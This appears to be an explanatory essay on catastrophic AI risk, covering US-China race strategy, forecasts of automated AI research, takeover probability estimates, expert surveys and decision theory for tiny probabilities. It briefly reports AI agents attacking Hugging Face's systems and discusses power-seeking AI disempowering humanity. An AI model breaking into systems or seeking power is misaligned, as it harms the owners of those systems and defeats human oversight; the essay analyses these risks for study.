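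If the rival's risk were 8 percent, the same precautions would leave the overall risk unchanged, and if it were lower, they would reduce the overall risk. Even with the careless rival, they would reduce the overall risk to 9 percent if the first state's lead were so large that its chance of winning fell only to 75 percent. So the case against restraint depends on how careless the rival is and how much of the lead the precautions use up. It also assumes that the rival would carry on as before, but the rival may be hurrying partly because it fears the leader.

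Some analysts doubt that the race has an end point. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, another RAND paper, predicts a long competition in which countries gain by spreading AI through their economies. If that is right, a country loses little by developing a new capability a few months after its rival, and governments have much less reason to skip safety work or attack a rival's laboratory.

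### Keeping options open, and starting to talk

In 2026 RAND advised the United States not to commit to one theory of the AI race. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, described in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), aims to secure American advantage while ensuring that humanity survives and controls its future. The right policy depends on five open questions: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether states can restrain themselves, whether one state can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations.

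RAND compares seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a verified moratorium and faster development through competition. A moratorium makes little sense if states can't restrain themselves, and neither does threatening to destroy foreign programmes if such attacks would fail. RAND therefore wants the government to fund measures now that would help in many possible futures. These include safety research, better knowledge of AI projects at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans.

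The advice is sensible while the answers remain unclear, but some options may not stay available. A company can't easily regain control of an AI system that has escaped, and China may see American preparations to disable foreign projects as a sign that an attack is coming. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current US policy mostly resembles the strategy of faster development. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

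The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. In November 2024 their leaders agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

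On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two governments also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Learning a cheaper way to test a model makes it easier for a country to be careful. In the racing game, the danger rises when a country learns instead that a rival is close behind, which may encourage it to cut corners.

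Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in China. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, VOA reported. Liao wants clear rules on which decisions people must make themselves, because commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Without such rules, an officer spending 20 seconds approving a name on a list could count as human involvement.

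The incident channel may be more useful in the short term. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that the company hasn't noticed, as OpenAI at first didn't notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

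## How likely these outcomes are: forecasts, base rates and their limits

RAND lists how close the danger is among its open questions about the AI race. Published estimates of the probability of disaster range from less than 0.1 percent to about 50 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences between the questions in what counts as a disaster and how soon it has to happen.

### When AI might do the research alone

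The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its latest forecast on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human research team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Neither forecast is about a catastrophe, and neither would be wrong if companies paused and the systems came later.

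The group had been much less confident in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an easier milestone, AI so useful for coding that a company would sooner fire its human programmers than give it up. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070. Three months later, Lifland had moved his median for the harder milestone, the superhuman researcher, from about 2030 to 2027.

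METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, did most to change the group's minds. In August, even the boldest version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 percent. Either something unlikely happened, or METR's estimate is too high, or the model was wrong. The group has looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

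The group has also kept using the model. One of the new forecasts, a median of February 2027, uses only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. Those runs are unusual for the model, which has just missed badly, so they deserve less trust than its ordinary runs did in August. Simpler methods that extend recent trends give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their rough agreement offers limited reassurance because they rely heavily on data from one company. Three methods also agreed in August, and the group took that as an encouraging sign.

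Others who follow the same evidence expect slower progress. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Greenblatt told Patel, before METR's report appeared, that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI has since measured its own progress using a method similar to METR's and found only a small speed-up. If the acceleration is mostly limited to Anthropic, the case for 2027 is considerably weaker.

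### Christiano's numbers

Paul Christiano's warnings in November drew attention partly because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. Reports of these warnings are easy to misread because he has answered several different questions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, took two of his figures from a podcast. A third appears in Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, and the other figures come from his lectures.

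| Event | Period | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, unless the industry slows down | Within a year | Maybe one in three |
| AI takeover | Within a year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | Within a year | Maybe 20 percent |
| AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk", with no number |
| AI takeover, if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way | No date given | About a coin flip |

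These estimates are compatible. The 20 percent is higher than the 10 percent because it includes people harmed by a failed takeover or by other collateral damage. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, the first two rows imply that he gives a takeover about a 30 percent chance once superintelligence exists. Wilkins presented the coin flip as the odds for the next year or so, but Christiano tied it to reckless development, not to a particular year.

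Christiano says that no model or reference class supports such numbers, and that any figure is somebody's opinion. A year without a takeover would reveal little about whether his opinion was right, because he already gives that outcome a 90 percent chance, not much less than a sceptic who gives it 100 percent. The forecast of a superhuman researcher is much easier to check, since the group that made it expects one by the end of 2027.

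Some people inside the companies give figures as high as his. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews filmed by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one in two, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative. The opinions are also not independent, since Mother Jones describes a small community whose members know one another (Cotra and Christiano are married), and many of them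 changed their forecasts after reading the same METR report.

### What larger groups expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

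| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even in their rapid scenario, the experts give only 1 percent by 2030, so they would have to disagree with Christiano about more than the speed of progress. But their question does not count a takeover that leaves most people alive. The survey also closed before the attack on Hugging Face and METR's report on Anthropic, so the panel may be more worried now.

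AI Impacts, a research group, surveys a wider group of researchers. The latest results appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one question, about the chance, with no time limit, of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

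Only about a tenth of the 19,874 invitations got a reply, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. But AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less. Results can depend heavily on who answers. When organisers asked a similar question at a Harvard event about AI risk, the audience's median answer was around 50 percent.

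The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. One would expect these dates to be close, since a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an even larger gap, of 69 years, in the 2023 survey. Because their answers can shift by half a century with the wording, the respondents probably do not have a settled view of when these machines will arrive, and their estimates of extinction deserve at least as much doubt.

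A looser definition of catastrophe can produce far higher numbers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results within five years on current trends. A million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion could qualify as catastrophic. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85 percent or more. The risks clearly overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but these figures are still not directly comparable with the panel's 1 percent for the death of a tenth of humanity.

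### How good the forecasters have been

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers wrote forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2 and 12 percent. Months of argument, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

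The institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 percent. AI reached it in July 2025. But across all subjects neither group was clearly more accurate, and people who did well on short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The results are therefore little help in choosing between 0.38 and 3 percent.

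The institute's newer panel may have the same weakness. In spring 2026 its median expert predicted that the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. METR added Mythos Preview to its measurements on 8 May, before the survey closed, and that model was already at about the level the panel expected by the end of the year. Forecasters who keep underestimating the speed of progress should probably give more weight to the panel's rapid scenario. But such underestimates don't show that the panel is also too optimistic about what happens in that scenario, because forecasting a test score is very different from forecasting whether people will keep control.

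### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews can reveal reasons that a survey misses. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry or non-profits.

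Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their main concerns were that it would speed up every other danger (raised in 18 interviews) and that laws and institutions would fall behind (raised in 17). Six worried that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everyone else. Many also expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves.

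Only two researchers dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but academics were more likely than company researchers to doubt that this would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers tended to see a clear path of small improvements, while academics saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance.

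The two sides explained their disagreement differently. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, while academics had not. Academics said their field had learned to be sceptical after decades of broken promises, and that companies exaggerate to please investors. Both explanations are plausible. Company staff see evidence that outsiders don't, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies.

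The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on automated research or intelligence explosions, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. They also sought out dissenters and do not claim a consensus. The interviews are most useful for showing what participants disagree about, which is mainly whether AI can learn to choose good research problems.

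### Multiplying the steps

Splitting a vague estimate into steps can make it more careful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that each of six steps would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last two columns below show every estimate shifted by ten percentage points, capped at 100 percent.

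| Step | Carlsmith | All lower | All higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes and carries out plans and understands its situation | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
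| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Few people could justify choosing 40 percent over 30 or 50 for the third step, yet changes of that size in every row produce results that differ eightfold. Someone who thinks such AI is nearly here, and that companies will certainly build it, can set the first two steps to 100 percent. This gives a result of 9.9 percent, even if their view of the danger itself hasn't changed.

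By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He had recognised from the start that some disasters would not fit all six steps, which is a reason to set the estimate above the product of the steps' probabilities. In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he argued more generally that people who can foresee that advanced AI will frighten them when it arrives should adjust their estimates now.

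Some critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think long chains of probabilities systematically understate risk. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90 percent for any step will give a ten-step story at most a 35 percent chance, however likely it really is. People also find it hard to estimate a step's probability as if all the earlier steps had happened. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, steps three, four and five have probabilities of 70, 90 and 70 percent; if it isn't, they have probabilities of 10, 40 and 10 percent. The averages match Carlsmith's estimates of 40, 65 and 40 percent. But if step three happens, AI is probably hard to control, so step four becomes 84 percent likely and, if that happens too, step five becomes 66 percent likely. This raises the probability of the whole chain from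 5 percent to 11 percent.

Chains also correct for a common error. People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps accounts for that. Carlsmith's chain is most useful for finding where two people disagree. Its final figure is a poor measure of the danger, and anyone quoting the 5 percent should say that Carlsmith has abandoned it.

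### Eighty years without an accidental nuclear war

Past events can replace some of this judgement, but not for AI that outclasses people, because no such AI has existed. For autonomous weapons, the closest long record is that of nuclear weapons, which have existed for about 80 years without causing an accidental war.

Statisticians use the rule of three for such records. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/*n*. This bound is the probability *p* at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no event in *n* trials. That chance is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 0.05 when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. For 80 years without an event, the bound is about 3.75 percent a year.

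Eighty years without an accidental nuclear war is very weak reassurance. An annual risk of 3.75 percent would mean an 85 percent chance of such a war within the next 50 years, while an annual risk of 0.1 percent would mean about a 5 percent chance. The record fits the lower rate better but does not rule out the higher one. False alarms show that a war could have started, but nobody knows how close each one came to starting it. The record may also make the past look safer than it was, because people can only look back on it if they survived.

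The rule assumes that the future resembles the past, and autonomous weapons might change that. For nearly all of those 80 years, people decided whether to launch after a warning, and large autonomous fleets belonging to rival states have never fought. Even if such fleets faced each other for five years without war, the rule would only give an upper bound of 60 percent on the yearly risk of war.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

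Sometimes an expert has a theory that gives a very low probability. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why such a figure needs correcting. Their main example was the physicists' argument that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth. The argument might be sound, or it might contain a mistake, so the true probability is an average of two cases:

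P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an expert puts a risk at one in a million, but the argument behind that figure has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 percent if it were. The possible flaw adds 1 percent of 1 percent, or one in ten thousand, which makes the total risk about a hundred times the expert's figure. Because nearly all of that total comes from the possible flaw, making the calculation more precise would hardly change it, but having other people check the argument might.

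American scientists made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as almost inert. The AI Futures model may be a smaller example. A forecaster who had allowed a one-in-five chance that the model was wrong, and a 30 percent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration in that case, would have put the overall chance of that acceleration at about 9 percent instead of 4.

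The correction can also lower a high estimate. If an argument implies a 50 percent risk of an AI takeover but has a 40 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 percent if it were flawed, the overall risk is about 30 percent. So doubt about arguments makes both very high and very low estimates less extreme. To work out by how much, someone still has to estimate the risk that would remain if the argument failed. For the collider, other physics and a long history of natural cosmic-ray collisions help with that estimate, but for superhuman AI there is very little evidence to base it on.

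### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no similar cases for human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers use physics to predict an asteroid's path, but AI has no comparable theory. The third is personal judgement, which they think gives feelings a false appearance of precision.

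Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good forecasting record solves the problem. Forecasters learn from events that happen often enough for them to discover their mistakes. Disasters are too rare for that, so a forecaster could exaggerate the risk of one tenfold for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers that most citizens have no reason to accept.

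The usual reply is that doing nothing also assumes a probability. A government that refuses to pay for a precaution acts as if the danger were too unlikely to justify the cost, even if no official writes down a figure. Refusing to estimate the risk can hide an assumption that would look weak if stated.

The reply shows that governments cannot avoid judging the odds, but it doesn't justify any particular estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that governments can choose policies that would be worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities. This works well for measures that impose little burden, such as making companies report serious incidents, but less well for a long pause in AI development, which may look essential if the risk is 30 percent and wasteful if it is 0.1 percent. The existing evidence can't establish the probability well enough to settle that choice, but it can still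 show that someone who claims to know the probability is overconfident.

### Which outcomes are still tails

Some of these outcomes are too likely to count as tail risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Fully automated AI research is also too likely to count as a tail in the forecasts of Lifland's group, Mowshowitz and Greenblatt, which differ mainly about the year. Many academics are more doubtful that such automation would lead to runaway capability gains.

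Loss of control is harder to classify. On Christiano's figures it is too likely to be a tail risk even over the next few years, and Irving's figure for extinction is higher still. The AI Impacts median of 10 percent is on the border. The tournament's superforecasters put human extinction by AI well inside the tail. The institute's 2026 panel did the same, at least until 2050, for a broader outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity. The estimates of most large groups therefore support the term "tail risk", but many of the people who work most closely with these systems think the risk is too likely for that term.

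Whether an outcome is a tail risk also depends on the period considered. An accidental nuclear war with a probability of 0.5 percent a year is a tail risk for this year's budget, but at that rate the chance of at least one over a century is 39 percent.

There is no credible estimate of the chance of catastrophe from autonomous weapons alone. The institute's forecasters named autonomous or AI-assisted military systems as a likely cause of a harmful event, after faults in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, but such an event could be a single bad strike that kills 50 people. PPC Land reports that the MIT experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21 percent chance of causing catastrophe within five years. That figure combines several dangers and uses the looser definition. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) calls the use of AI in nuclear command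 the most serious long-term risk from military AI, but does not estimate how likely it is.

One could estimate the risk from autonomous weapons as Carlsmith does, by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that autonomous fleets had a 1 percent chance each year of starting a clash, a tenth of clashes became major wars, and a tenth of those became nuclear. The risk of nuclear war by this route would then be one in 10,000 a year. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the risk could be anywhere from about one in 270,000 to one in 370. No survey or historical record yet narrows that range much.

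## How much weight a small chance of an enormous loss deserves

If autonomous weapons carried a one in 10,000 chance each year of starting a nuclear war that killed five billion people, the expected loss would be 500,000 lives a year, roughly the number of people murdered worldwide each year. Governments spend heavily on preventing murder, and the similar expected loss might justify spending as much on preventing such a war. That case is weaker than the one for preventing murder because the one in 10,000 is a guess, while murder rates come from records, and because the spending might not reduce the risk.

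### The break-even probability

Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C* and removes a share *s* of the risk. The expected loss falls from *p* × *L* to *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*, so the precaution saves *p* × *s* × *L*. It is worth its cost if *p* is higher than

p* = C / (L × s)

The break-even probability is the chance of catastrophe at which a precaution's expected benefit equals its cost. For example, a precaution might cost $200 billion and remove 10 percent of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. If each life counts as $1 million, the loss is $8 quadrillion and the break-even probability is 0.025 percent, or one in 4,000. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, about 15 times the break-even probability. On that estimate the precaution is well worth its cost,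 as long as the $200 billion pays for protection until 2100.

The answer changes if the precaution works less well.

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 25% |

The tournament's median AI expert put the risk at 3 percent, eight times the superforecasters' figure. Both groups should support the precaution if it removes at least 1 percent of the risk and oppose it if it removes 0.01 percent. They disagree only if it removes around 0.1 percent. Many debates about how likely a disaster is would therefore be more useful if they were about whether a precaution works. Evidence on that is also often easier to get, because some precautions can be tested repeatedly, unlike extinction. For example, a company can plant faults in its records and count how many its reviewers catch.

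A smaller disaster justifies less spending on prevention. If a war between autonomous fleets killed 10 million people and stayed conventional, the loss would be $10 trillion at the same value per life. A $200 billion precaution that removed 10 percent of the risk would then be worthwhile only if the chance of such a war was above 20 percent. A $2 billion precaution with the same effect would break even at 0.2 percent.

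### Jones's estimates

The economist Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies most models of AI improving AI, addresses prevention spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He models a single risk of extinction at the end of a decade. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. He values each life at $10 million, the figure American agencies commonly use, and gives no weight to people not yet born.

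Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. If only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, the figure is 5.9 percent. If the model also gives weight to one future generation as large as today's population, it is 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

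Jones's main result, that a 1 percent risk justifies spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, is hard to reconcile with his own inputs. He values removing all the avoidable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP, yet the spending adds up to 158 percent. The March 2025 draft seems to weigh the value of a life against one year's consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. If the formula used ten years' consumption and nothing else changed, spending anything at all would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4 percent, and spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year would be the right response to a 10 percent risk.

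How much the spending reduces the risk matters just as much. Jones's main case implies that $200 billion would remove about 0.2 percent of the risk, compared with 10 percent in the example above. He offers no data for this, and the first $200 billion might remove far more if spent on the most promising measures.

Jones's simpler argument still holds. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, a programme that removed all of it would be worth between 5 and 6 percent of GDP a year. One that removed a tenth of it would be worth about half a percent, still well over $100 billion a year. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, for a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, though he accepts that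 this may not have been the right amount.

### When the expected loss has no finite value

Both calculations assume a largest possible loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) studied hazards for which nobody knows that limit. He showed, in what he called the dismal theorem, that the expected harm from such hazards can grow without limit as the analysis includes worse and worse outcomes.

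Suppose there is an endless series of possible disasters, each of which leaves people with a tenth as much to live on as the one before and does ten times as much harm. If each is one-fifth as likely as the one before, it adds twice as much to the expected harm, and the total is infinite. If each is only one-twentieth as likely, it adds half as much, and the total is finite.

Weitzman argued that tails fat enough to cause this problem are hard to avoid. Scientists must estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary. If they knew the spread exactly, they might be able to describe the outcomes with a bell curve, whose extremes quickly become too rare to matter. Because they don't, they must average over many possible bell curves, some very wide, and the average has a power-law tail. More data make that tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

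Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen hazards that might be comparable to climate change, though he considered climate change more worrying. He was less afraid of asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often they hit, and of genetically modified crops, because countless mutations have already occurred through evolution. We have neither reassurance about AI that outclasses people, so by Weitzman's test it looks more like climate change than like an asteroid.

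William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs very strong conditions. The tail must be very fat compared with people's aversion to risk, and having nothing to live on must be infinitely bad. A society that accepted the second condition would, absurdly, spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.

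Nordhaus also studied falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe declines were common, but the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply unless people were much more risk-averse than they normally seem. This is weaker evidence about AI than about ordinary economic disasters, since no country in the data lost control to machines, and a collapsing country could usually trade with others that were doing well. Nordhaus himself listed "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify paying attention to tails.

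His most useful objection is that the theorem contains no policy. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect what a government does, even if they make the expected loss infinite. In the break-even formula, *s* is then zero. Nordhaus suggests checking whether the best policy keeps changing as the analysis includes rarer events. A building code might keep houses 100 metres from a geological fault to allow for the worst earthquake in a century. If allowing for the worst in 10,000 years barely changes that distance, the planners can stop considering rarer earthquakes.

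If only people alive today count, the loss from human extinction has an upper limit, so the expected loss is finite. Weitzman anticipated this kind of answer. His model avoids an infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, but the result then depends on that minimum, and nobody has a good way to choose it. The break-even probability likewise depends on the value placed on humanity's survival, which nobody has a good way to choose either. If survival is worth 100 times as much as the 8 billion lives in the earlier example, the break-even probability falls from one in 4,000 to one in 400,000.

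### Pascal's mugging

A person who always follows expected value can be exploited. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, claims to have magical powers, and promises to repay him with happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. That offer is worth 100 happy days on average, and the money in the wallet is worth one to Pascal, so he hands over the wallet.

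Philosophers call this way of choosing fanaticism, the view that even a tiny probability of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh any certain one. Pascal could have resisted by becoming more suspicious as the promises grew, but only if his suspicion grew faster than the promises. It is hard to be sure that it always should.

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a simpler defence in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The threshold is hard to choose. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion.

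If people ignore every chance below some threshold, what they ignore depends on how they divide up the risk. Suppose a government ignores chances below one in a million, and a company releases 10,000 models, each with a one in two million chance of killing everyone. The government ignores every release, although together they carry a risk of about 0.5 percent. Barrington (2022) lists other problems with thresholds in *Deontological decision theory*. Someone who ignores an unlikely disaster has no reason to make it even less likely, and does not care whether it would kill a thousand people or a billion.

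Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every way of handling tiny probabilities has a serious drawback. Suppose a patient is certain to live one more happy year. A doctor offers a treatment that gives ten years instead, but works only 99 percent of the time. Most people would take it. The doctor then keeps offering new treatments, each giving ten times as many years as the last with 99 percent of the previous chance of success. After about 2,750 swaps, the patient has a one in a trillion chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die at once.

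The patient can accept the final gamble, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, or refuse one of the swaps, which they call timid. Refusing means giving up a tenfold gain to avoid a very slight increase in risk. Monton's threshold is an example of timidity. The only alternative is to say that each swap is an improvement but the last option is still worse than the first. This denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

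Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that recklessness is the least bad of these. People who reject it often say that extra value counts for less once there is already a lot. But then the right choice can depend on how much value exists in places and times that the choice can't affect. Someone deciding whether to take a gamble that could save many lives might first have to find out how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds this harder to accept than fanaticism.

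Even if he is right, fanaticism gives very little practical guidance on AI. Building AI quickly may carry a tiny chance of ruining an enormously valuable future, and so may building it slowly. A fanatic has to compare these two probabilities, and nobody has evidence precise enough to say which is larger.

### Whether a risk of 1 percent is a mugging

Most of the disputed estimates for AI are far above one in 10 quadrillion, and people routinely act on probabilities of a few percent or less. Quiggin (2018) notes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the UN's climate panel calls anything below 5 percent "extremely unlikely", a label that would fit most of the risks people insure against, including car crashes. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Monton's threshold would exclude none of these risks, and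 Buffon's would exclude very few.

However, the chance that a precaution prevents disaster also matters. It equals *p* × *s*, the probability of disaster multiplied by the share of that risk the precaution removes. If the risk is 1 percent and a government programme removes a tenth of it, that chance is one in 1,000. If a single donation removes a billionth of the risk, the chance is one in 100 billion. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses such a chance to construct a new mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the minute probability that an everyday act affects humanity's long-term future.

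EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that working on such risks is like voting. One vote may have only a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, but few people think voting is the same kind of mistake as Pascal's. The comparison is persuasive if many small contributions add up, but it doesn't support a project that would achieve nothing even with a thousand times the money. The puzzle about tiny probabilities hardly arises for governments, because they can pay for whole programmes. Their problem is that they don't know whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

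### Choosing without probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to the theory that people should maximise expected utility. Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under maximin, a person chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, a person works out how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and chooses the option for which this gap is smallest.

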